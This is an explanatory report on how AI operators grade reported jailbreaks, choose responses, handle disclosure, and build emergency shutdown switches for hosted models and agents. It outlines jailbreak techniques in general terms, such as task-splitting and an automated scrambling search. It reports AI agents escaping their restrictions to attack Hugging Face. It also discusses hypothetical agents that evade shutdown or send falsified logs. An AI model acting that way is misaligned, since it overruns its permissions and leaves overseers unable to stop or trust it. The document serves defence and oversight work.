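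### Wrongful bans and appeals

The threat reports don't give an error rate for bans. Recent evidence on mistaken bans comes from Meta's social networks, where the scale and rules are different. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and rejected the couple's appeal a week later, with no further review allowed. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

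Meta replied that its older tools had made the bans in question, and that its new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. But these percentages don't show how many people Meta wrongly bans. If human reviewers made 100,000 mistakes a year, 13 percent fewer would still be 87,000, and if the new tools reviewed twice as many accounts at that lower error rate, they would make 174,000.

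Another woman lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers had taken them over. AI operators face the same problem with stolen API keys, where the harmful requests are real but the account holder didn't send them. An automated appeal that only rechecks the requests will reach the same wrong answer. The reviewer has to ask who sent them, and should be someone who took no part in the original decision.

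A ban can close the business of a programmer whose product runs on a model, as it did for the English teachers. An operator can limit the damage by suspending the account before deleting anything and by telling the owner which rule it thinks he broke. The operator may have to leave out how it found him, since a real misuser would learn from the explanation.

Figures on successful appeals would give outsiders only a rough idea of the error rate, because many innocent people never appeal and some guilty ones do. A second team could measure it better by reviewing a random sample of bans without knowing the first team's verdict. That team and anyone deciding an appeal need the original conversations, so the operator has to keep a banned user's records until the time for appeal has passed, even if it normally deletes records after 30 days.

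## Grading a reported jailbreak and choosing a response

Even if the operator bans the man who attacked the hospital, anyone else with an account can still use the method he posted on the forum. The operator has to work out how dangerous the method is and repair the safeguard it gets past. It has to do this for many methods at once, since users, paid testers and hobbyists keep finding new ones. Most of what they report is minor, but a few reports need action within hours. The operator can't rely on anyone's first impression to tell which, because someone who has spent a week on a jailbreak will tend to think it matters, and the operator's staff have reasons to hope it doesn't.

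### Checking the report

A useful report names the model and version and includes the whole exchange. In its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic pays only the first person to report each problem, and only if the report is detailed enough to reproduce it. Duplicates are still informative, because if five strangers report the same trick in one week, attackers can probably find it too.

Staff then try to reproduce the result, but some reports don't show a real jailbreak. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that after one researcher's public claim about Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

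Failing to reproduce a reported jailbreak is weak evidence that it doesn't work, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A jailbreak that works one time in ten has about a 12 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row, and an attacker with a script can keep trying. Staff therefore need to run the method many times, record how often it succeeds, and reword it to see which variations also work.

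Next they compare the result with what people can get elsewhere. Anthropic did this with the Amazon researchers' report that led to the June suspension of Fable 5. It found that at least eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the same exploit demonstration, although the US government had thought the report serious enough to restrict Fable 5.

This comparison must cover both the other models' skill and their safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It put the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. If a $300 jailbreak of another model yields equally good attack code, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little.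 If the other model can't write such code, its weak safeguards don't matter to the comparison.

Finally, staff check whether the model broke a rule. Trajectory Labs, the firm that tested Fable 5.1, reported 11 candidate jailbreaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one consisted of finding and repairing a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each permissible. Anthropic may have read its policy correctly, but some of these sessions ended with a working exploit, with a second model's help. An operator that closes such a report as "not a jailbreak" should still pass it to the team that looks for misuse across several conversations.

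### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades what remains after these checks. Anthropic developed it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. CJS has five levels: CJS-0 is only informational, and the rest rise from CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

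| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do as much | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of task or target it works on | A single software flaw | Many different attack tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the known trick into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
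| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the trick | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | Already public |

Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, which is separate from ease of weaponisation, or how little prompting skill the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak might require an expert prompter but produce attack code that the prompter could never have written. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the results that work.

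If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the reviewers add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level. They may not lower that level, but they may raise it if, for example, a single output is dangerous in itself, the weakness will take a long time to repair, or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others still open. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples, which range from a publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many attack tasks (CJS-4) to a database attack found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

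Another example uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used piece of logging software. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have done so, which makes the capability gain large. If the jailbreak worked only on this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, but the reviewers could raise the final level because the output was a new, hard-to-find flaw in software that many organisations ran. Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer from the model. The capability gain is zero and the grade is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

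A grade can therefore fall without anyone fixing anything, so it needs a date. Grading this way is sensible for one jailbreak, but it has the same weakness as marginal risk. Several developers can each record a zero on the grounds that the others' models give the same help.

Adding the scores can also underrate a narrow but dangerous jailbreak. Suppose each axis is scored out of four. A public jailbreak that gives a small gain on many tasks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret one that gives expert-level help with a single type of attack might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, even if that attack could shut down a power grid. Reviewers can correct this with the rule for raising a grade, but they may choose not to use it.

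Anthropic applied the four axes in its September documentation for Fable 5.1, where it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the CJS axes. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its support would bring the approach to Anthropic's main competitors.

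### A scheme for governments

In June 2026, Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed a different set of axes, mainly for US officials. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields. Depth is whether it lasts for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task by an agent. Unlocks are the dangerous capabilities it makes available. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or repeat it.

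The fake classroom exercise from the hospital case shows how the two schemes differ. On the CJS scale, it gets the full score for discoverability because it is on a public forum, and it scores high for ease, but its overall grade depends on whether other tools write equally good attack code. On Hayum's axes, it works for many requests in one field, lasts for a conversation, and has spread about as far as a jailbreak can.

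Hayum's depth axis separates jailbreaks that yield single answers from those that last through a long task, a difference the CJS scale can only cover under other headings. An attacker has to assemble single answers, whereas a jailbreak that lasts may let an agent carry out the whole break-in. Hayum's scheme also covers biology and other fields, while CJS is only for cybersecurity. But he offers no scores and no way to combine the axes, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

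Neither scheme has an axis for how many companies' models the same jailbreak works on. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes a score from 0 to 10 that takes this into account. The number of companies affected matters for the response because repairing one model does little if the jailbreak still works on five others of similar ability.

Both schemes also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a very different event from the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's live systems. The travel company, whose booking assistant can't run code, might safely ignore a jailbreak that should make a hospital disconnect its AI agent at once. A deployer therefore has to adjust the developer's grade to its own product. Resilient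 Cyber expects most organisations won't do this, since most didn't do it with CVSS.

Evidence of actual use is missing too. For software flaws, a separate system estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The operator of a hosted model can often get better evidence by searching its stored conversations for the jailbreak. After the public claim about Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. Such a search can miss reworded versions, but it can also show, for example, that twenty accounts are already using a jailbreak that looked obscure.

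### The ladder of responses

The responses Hayum describes range from patching the specific jailbreak, through wider corrections to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. An operator can also tighten its classifier's threshold, which is quicker than retraining the classifier.

A targeted patch usually means retraining the classifier on the reported method and variations on it. The classifier that Anthropic built after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Patching works poorly when attackers can easily find another jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a search method that UK AISI developed in February 2026, starts with harmful prompts that a model always refuses and scrambles their text until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score and raises it by improving a piece of added text while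 gradually removing the scrambling. An attacker can repeat this search after each patch, so the operator needs a broader fix.

Tightening the classifier's threshold takes effect almost immediately and may stop variations of the jailbreak that nobody has reported. It helps only if the classifier still scores the jailbroken requests somewhat higher than harmless ones. Otherwise, any threshold that catches them would also block too many harmless requests.

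Identity gating limits the affected capability to users the operator has vetted. An operator that already runs a scheme like the one in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) could respond to a jailbreak by requiring the same checks for that capability. Withdrawal removes the tool or model for everyone.

Neither proposal assigns a response to every grade. The table gives one reasonable way to do it. The top and bottom examples are Anthropic's, and the rest is illustrative.

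| Grade | Example | Response | First action within |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Database attack from a common tutorial | Record it and check again when the model changes | No deadline |
| CJS-1 | Slight help with one task after many skilled attempts | Include it in the next routine classifier update | Weeks |
| CJS-2 | Reliable help with one type of flaw, known to few people | Build a targeted patch and search the logs for use | Days |
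| CJS-3 | Help with many attack tasks beyond what other models offer, not yet public | Tighten the threshold, and restrict the capability to vetted users if that fails | One day |
| CJS-4 | Public prompt that works across many attack tasks | Withdraw the affected tool or model until a repair passes testing | Hours |

The mildest response often takes the longest to put in place. In the hospital case, the engineers needed two days for a patch, while the duty manager could turn off the code tool in ten minutes. With a serious jailbreak, the operator may have to start with one of the more severe responses and ease restrictions as repairs become ready.

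The grade alone shouldn't determine the response. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines and now uses a decision framework, because the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected system. A CJS-2 jailbreak that criminals are already using may deserve a faster response than a CJS-3 jailbreak that only a trusted tester knows about.

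Anthropic has said that it will begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, but confirmation takes time. Suppose staff need three hours to check a report of a public prompt that gets a tool to write working attack code. Turning the tool off for those hours would cost honest users $20,000, and leaving it on would cost victims $500,000 if the report is right. Turning it off costs less on average if the report has more than a 4 percent chance of being right. But an operator that acted on every report with a 5 percent chance of being right would let pranksters and competitors turn off its service with hoaxes. Requiring staff to reproduce the jailbreak once before a precautionary shutdown would deter most hoaxes and might take only minutes. The operator can set such conditions in advance as part of its shutdown triggers.

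After a repair, staff also need to check that older jailbreaks haven't started working again. 0DIN tests new models against every jailbreak in its collection that has ever worked. Its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* counted 11 methods that still worked on Fable 5 before the suspension.

### Where researchers can send a jailbreak

All of this depends on people reporting what they find to the operator. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The programme pays nothing, but its terms are unusually open, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish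 it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies.

Researchers report jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through a more closed channel. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts universal jailbreaks all year from admitted researchers and gives those researchers free access to a model with its current classifiers. Participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks involving such weapons also puts every finding under an NDA.

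Secrecy is useful because a published prompt could help someone build a weapon before the developer repairs the model. But a permanent ban on disclosure stops a researcher from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, let researchers describe their work in general terms once the model is repaired or a set waiting period ends, and always allow them to notify governments and other affected developers.

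Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says it excludes them because such problems need long-term work by several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. They also tried the feedback buttons that Google offers instead, but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and received no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. One possible reason for such silence is that a company's record of a danger may help to prove negligence if someone later sues.

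A developer that receives a jailbreak report can warn others. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says member companies have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Outsiders can't tell how quickly companies share them or how often sharing leads to a fix.

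### Who should do the grading

Developers mostly grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a company proud of its safeguards has an incentive to understate any failure. They have an interest too, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, but the incentive they describe is clear.

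The CJS scale only partly removes it. Reviewers can't lower the final level, but that rule doesn't stop them from scoring an axis too low to begin with. The temptation is strongest for capability gain, where a zero ends the process. Outsiders also find that axis hardest to check, because they would need to know what the model can do without its safeguards.

The developer still has to assign the first grade, because it has the logs and the unprotected model and may have only hours to act. An outside expert could review the grade afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an appeals process in which the developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how often that happened.

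In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently, tell every affected developer at once and publish figures on how long repairs take. CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned and publishing advisories after a fix. Resilient Cyber also recommends moving the grading standard to a body that the developers don't control, and favours a project of the security organisation OWASP, of which its author is a founding member.

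A clearinghouse would hold many jailbreaks that still worked, making it an attractive target for thieves. It also could not force developers to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but it too relies on developers choosing to respond.

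## How an emergency shutdown works and what it can reach

An emergency shutdown stops harm quickly, but others still have to fix the underlying weakness. In the hospital case, the duty manager turned off the code tool while the engineers worked on the classifier.

In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that an organisation can carry out an emergency shutdown at many levels, from the software around a model down to its chips and power supply. Each level has at least one owner with the technical means to stop something there, who may not be the developer. Each level also offers narrow and broad measures. Whoever orders a stop has to find out where the harm is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

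### From one account to a whole data centre

The table applies those questions to seven layers, starting with the narrowest.

| Layer | Who holds the switch | What stops | What else stops with it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account or key | Operator, or a deployer for its own customers | One customer's requests | Honest work on a stolen or shared key | The old key fails on servers in every region |
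| Tool or feature | Operator | One ability, such as running code, for everyone | All legitimate use of the tool | Test calls fail, and the tool's log shows no new runs |
| Model version | Developer, and each cloud host that runs the version | Every request to that version | Products that rely on it | Requests get a refusal or the fallback, and no server still has the version loaded |
| Service | Operator | Every request to every model | All customers' work, including that of people fighting the attack | Test requests from outside fail, and traffic falls to zero |
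| Network | Operator, cloud host or internet provider | Traffic to and from chosen addresses | Other services at those addresses, and perhaps the operator's own monitoring | Connections fail in both directions |
| Chips | Cloud host or data centre | Whatever runs on those chips | Other jobs on the same machines | Power use falls to idle, and the jobs don't restart elsewhere |
| Data centre | The site's owner, or the electricity company for the grid supply | Everything in the building | Unrelated customers' work, and possibly the neighbours' power | Meters on the grid supply and the generators both read zero |

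An operator can sometimes shut down part of an account's activity without closing the whole account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. Closing an account may take longer than it appears to, because servers often check requests against a recent copy of the list of valid keys instead of the master list. A cancelled key then works until the copy expires.

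The duty manager's order applied to the next layer, the tool. The usual mistake in shutting down a tool is to remove its button from the website but leave other companies' programs able to call it through the API. Withdrawing a model version can also be incomplete, because the same version may be running at several cloud hosts, each with its own switch. Going back to an older version restores service quickly but also brings back any weaknesses the newer version had fixed.

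At the network layer, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many addresses. Blocking one address hardly delays an attacker who can route traffic through another. Cutting all the connections is more effective against an agent, but programs on the isolated machines keep running, and the operator may no longer be able to send commands to those machines.

Stopping chips can also fail to shut down a model, because large services use scheduling software that restarts any program that fails, on another machine if necessary. Engineers therefore have to cancel the job in the scheduler before they disconnect the chips.

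Shutting down a whole data centre is simple for someone inside the site who has the owner's consent. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers a local cut-off technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." An electricity company that cuts the supply from outside may achieve nothing, because data centres have their own backup power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), reports that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connection. A sudden cut can also affect other electricity customers. When one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid with 67 million customers, the power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, 404 Media reported.

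The first three layers are enough to handle most misuse of a hosted model. The lower layers matter when the operator can't or won't act, or when nobody is sure which account or program is doing the harm.

### Work in progress and credentials left behind

A switch that only refuses new requests would let work that is already running or queued continue. When the chatbot's code tool was switched off at ten past seven, some users had conversations open in which the tool was running, others had jobs submitted overnight that were still waiting in a queue, and a few had agents working on other companies' systems.

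Open sessions are the easiest to deal with. The operator can cut off an answer mid-sentence with little inconvenience to an honest user. It should close any session in which someone used the jailbreak, rather than pause it, because the jailbreak is still in the conversation history and may work again when the tool returns. The operator should also freeze queued jobs. Deleting them would destroy evidence and honest customers' work, and if the operator forgets them, the queue may deliver attack code an hour after the shutdown.

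Agents are harder to shut down because part of their work is already outside the operator's system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a shutdown can fail at an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally. The agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops. It may have handed its output to an automated pipeline that has already passed it on. The shutdown order may go to the wrong copy of the agent, or to a machine the agent has left. Carlucci and colleagues generated these scenarios with a language model's help and present them as possibilities to check, not observed failures, but most are familiar from ordinary computing.

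An abrupt stop can do damage, for example if a clinic's agent is moving patient records to a new database and is shut down after deleting the old copies but before writing the new ones. For such cases, the trade publication TechTarget recommends a session quarantine, which suspends the work without crashing everything that relies on it, and a way to restore files to an earlier state. But the agent shouldn't decide when it is ready to stop. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a shutdown that needs the program's cooperation can be delayed indefinitely if the program doesn't respond, so the software that runs the agent has to enforce a deadline.

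Stopping the model does not invalidate an agent's credentials. An agent that reads someone's mail or edits their files usually holds an access token, which lets one service act inside a person's account at another without the password. Whoever has the token can normally use it until it expires or the service that issued it cancels it.

Shutting down an AI system's servers may not stop an intruder who has already stolen users' access tokens. In March 2026, an intruder broke into Context, which makes an AI office assistant (Help Net Security, *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, 2026). Context shut down the cloud servers involved, but the intruder had already stolen users' tokens, according to Context's *Security Update*. Vercel, a web-hosting company, wasn't a Context customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the assistant every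 permission requested. The intruder appears to have entered Vercel's Google Workspace with a stolen token, which would have worked even with Context's servers off. The attacker took over the employee's account and used it to get further into Vercel's systems (Vercel, 2026).

The company that stops the product may also be unable to cancel every token. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift, a sales chatbot, to take data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft cancelled the tokens it managed centrally. Waxell, a software vendor, points out that customers who had set up their own connections had to revoke those themselves at each of the other services.

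An operator needs to record every credential an agent holds when it is issued, because the list will be hard to compile during an emergency. After any misuse of permissions, Carlucci and colleagues would also have the company revoke credentials derived from the original ones, remove accounts the agent created, and restore settings it changed. Short credential lifetimes help when the list is incomplete, because a forgotten token that expires after an hour can keep working for at most an hour after the model is shut down, while a thief could use a 90-day token for up to 90 days.

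Revoking an agent's credentials is also a second way to stop it. If the command to end the program fails, an agent without credentials can still produce text but can no longer log in anywhere. MuleSoft's product works partly by blocking the credentials an agent needs.

### Building a switch that works when needed

Carlucci and colleagues derive design rules by listing dangerous states that a system could enter and turning each into a constraint. One of those states is a dependency that prevents safe rollback or shutdown. Under the matching constraint, the company must not create such a dependency at any point during operation. If one appears anyway, the company must restore its ability to shut the AI system down before the system takes any more safety-relevant actions. If the failure has already led to losses, the company must stop the system by other means, such as ending its programs at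 the infrastructure level, isolating it from the network or revoking its credentials, and then redesign whatever caused the problem.

Such dependencies are easy to create by accident. In December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service that took down the control plane in most of its large clusters. A control plane is the software engineers use to start and stop programs on a group of machines. The company identified the cause within minutes, but the outage lasted three hours, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. Programs can keep running after their control plane fails. If OpenAI's only emergency switch had worked through that control plane, the company could have been unable to stop a harmful program. A second shutdown route that uses different software and a different login avoids this problem.

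For the same reason, the shutdown mechanism should be independent of the AI system it stops. TechTarget advises keeping the switch outside the agent's reasoning and prompts. This is sound advice because a person who controls the agent through a jailbreak can tell it to disregard requests to stop. TechTarget also predicts that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it, which is too sweeping. Evidence that a stop has worked should also come from outside the system, for example from a network provider's traffic records. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that sends its owner falsified logs for weeks while it breaks into hospitals and utilities.

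The system also needs a safe default state for when the switch can't communicate with it. Under TechTarget's proposal, an agent that loses its connection to the controls goes into a locked or limited mode. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall a stricter version for data-centre chips, which would stop the system unless a message arrived every minute. An attacker can't defeat such a switch by cutting the connection, but ordinary faults can trigger it. If one message in 100,000 gets lost and a single loss stops the system, it will stop needlessly about five times a year, since a year has 525,600 minutes. Waiting for three missed messages in a row would prevent nearly all of these stops if losses were independent, but would delay a real emergency shutdown by about two minutes. Some systems need a safe state other than "off". An agent that adjusts the heating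 in a hospital, for example, should probably hold the last safe setting and hand over to a person.

A kill switch needs protection against unauthorised use because a blackmailer who steals the right login could take down every product built on a model. The operator can require a physical security key, record every use, and display exactly what is about to stop, which also helps to prevent mistakes. It can also require a second person's approval, but if that person takes 20 minutes to respond, the harm continues for those 20 minutes. A sensible compromise is to let one person stop an account or a tool but require two to stop the whole service. The company's risk management process should determine who those people are.

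Finally, the switch has to work fast enough. Carlucci and colleagues want detection and intervention to take less time than the AI system needs for any safety-relevant action. Where that is impossible, they would slow the system down or hold back its output until the people overseeing it have caught up. For example, an operator could delay an agent's outgoing payments by ten minutes, so that a shutdown that takes ten minutes might still stop them.

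### How much harm happens before the stop

If harm accumulates at a steady rate, the amount done before the stop is

harm before the stop = harm rate × time to stop

where the time to stop includes detection, decision and execution. The best-known example comes from finance. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code that the update unintentionally reactivated, and it began sending orders without keeping count of those already filled. In about 45 minutes the firm made more than four million trades and lost about $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, a stop within five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

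The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's staff had made the problem worse during the 45 minutes while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old code to run on those as well. An emergency shutdown has to be simpler than a repair, because the people using it may not yet know what has gone wrong.

Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a safeguard called kill functionality. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any market it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, so it can stop one without stopping them all. The rule covers only unexecuted orders because completed trades involve other parties, who may have a right to keep them. Similarly, shutting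 down an AI agent does not undo the effects on other people of an email it has sent or private photographs it has published.

Misuse often doesn't proceed at a steady rate, particularly after someone publishes a jailbreak. If the harm rate starts at *r* and doubles every *d* hours, the total after *T* hours is

harm = *r* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> − 1)

In the hospital case, stopping the tool took 11 hours and 10 minutes, including one hour for the decision. If readers of the forum initially obtained one attack program an hour, and that rate doubled every two hours, they would have had about 135 by the time the tool was switched off. Without the hour spent on the decision, they would have had about 95, or 30 percent fewer, although that hour was only 9 percent of the total time. The ten minutes it took to operate the switch would account for about eight programs. While harm is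 spreading, delays near the end do far more harm than their length suggests, because they add time when the rate is highest.

Detection is usually the longest part of an emergency shutdown. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nobody had told them to, so this wasn't misuse, but the same kind of switch would have stopped them. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. On 19 July, OpenAI got the alert that led it to its own agents, and it found evidence of their involvement the next day, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). Even an instantaneous switch used when that alert arrived would have prevented none of the attack, which had ended six days earlier.

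OpenAI has since changed how it detects incidents and how it decides whether to stop them. It says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios reports that responders must now pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, and that the company's goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. The time limit means that responders who are still undecided must pause the activity, whereas at most organisations they would keep discussing it.

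### How often the switch will fail

A fast switch is no use if it doesn't work on the day. Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this for decades through safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when sensors detect a dangerous condition. Most of the time such a system does nothing, so engineers can't judge it by how smoothly it runs. They ask instead how likely it is to fail when something calls on it, which they call the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The accidents that remain are those in which a demand meets a failed switch:

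remaining accident frequency = demand rate × PFD

An operator that expects four emergencies a year and has a switch that fails one time in 20 should expect 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 uncontrolled emergencies a year, or one every five years. It can lower this rate by having fewer emergencies or a more reliable switch. International standards grade industrial systems by their probability of failure on demand (PFD). For systems that seldom have to act, the second of the four grades requires a PFD between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

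Many failures are silent. A programmer renames a server, say, and the shutdown script no longer finds it, which nobody notices until somebody runs the script. If such faults occur at an average rate λ and tests find and repair them at intervals of τ, then for small values

PFD ≈ λ × τ / 2

because a fault has existed, on average, for half the interval. Take a switch that breaks silently once in five years, so that λ is 0.2 a year. Tested once a year, it has a PFD of about 0.1, and four emergencies a year would leave an uncontrolled one every two and a half years. With monthly tests, the PFD falls to about 0.008 and the interval grows to 30 years, without any change to the switch.

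Tests also provide evidence for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), but slowly. After 30 tests without a failure, an operator can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 tests without a failure. Few operators will ever shut down a whole service 300 times, but they could collect 300 results for account closures within weeks.

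A second switch adds less protection if both switches depend on the same system. If two switches each fail one time in 20, independently of each other, both fail together one time in 400, or 0.25 percent of the time. But if engineers reach both through the same login system, and that system is down 1 percent of the time, the chance that neither works is about 1.25 percent, five times as high. Most of that risk comes from the login system, so adding a third switch behind it would barely help.

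The comparison with industry is weakest for deliberate attacks, because all these figures cover only accidental failures. An attacker inside the operator's network may disable the switch before doing anything that would prompt its use. Colgan and colleagues make the same point about an AI system acting against its owners: an adversary would try to make several safeguards fail together, so their joint failure would not be a coincidence. An operator should therefore treat a calculated PFD as the best case for misuse by capable attackers.

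### Copies and substitutes

Every layer in the table depends on an identifiable operator who is willing to stop the machines. With open weights, whoever downloaded the model controls the first four switches, and someone misusing it won't use them. If that person runs the model at home, only their internet or electricity provider could interrupt them, and someone would have to find them first.

If a model's weights are stolen, the developer can shut down its own service completely, but that cuts off honest customers and leaves the thief's copy running. That copy is hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites able to run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to train it.

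Vermeer told Hall that stopping a system on a global scale would be almost impossible. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down a system confined to data centres is fairly straightforward, but that it is unclear whether any method would work on one that has spread across personal computers. The ideas they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Either would do great harm, and it is hard to imagine ordinary misuse that would justify it.

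Even when the model is hosted and the switch works, the misuser may move to another model. Investigators at Hugging Face did this for legitimate reasons after the July attack, because leading models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, according to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent*. A criminal can do the same, so the benefit of a shutdown depends on how much more the stopped model helps them than the next best one would. If a gang carries out ten attacks a week with the first model and eight with the second, the shutdown prevents two a week, plus any attacks the gang misses while it switches.

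Victims of an AI-driven attack often don't know whom to ask to shut the model down. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, it couldn't say which model was behind it or whether that model was hosted or open-weight, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It had to stop the attack from within its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, including one that nobody can shut down.

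### Switches built into chips

Since a developer can't recall a copied model, some researchers would put the shutdown switch in the hardware that every copy needs. In 2024 CNAS proposed chips that run only with a valid authorisation, which it compared to an operating licence. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar scheme in which an added processor holds a cryptographic certificate that a regulator renews periodically. A chip may also disable itself if someone tampers with it. If a stolen model were running on such chips, the regulator could stop it without the thief's cooperation by letting the chips' licences lapse.

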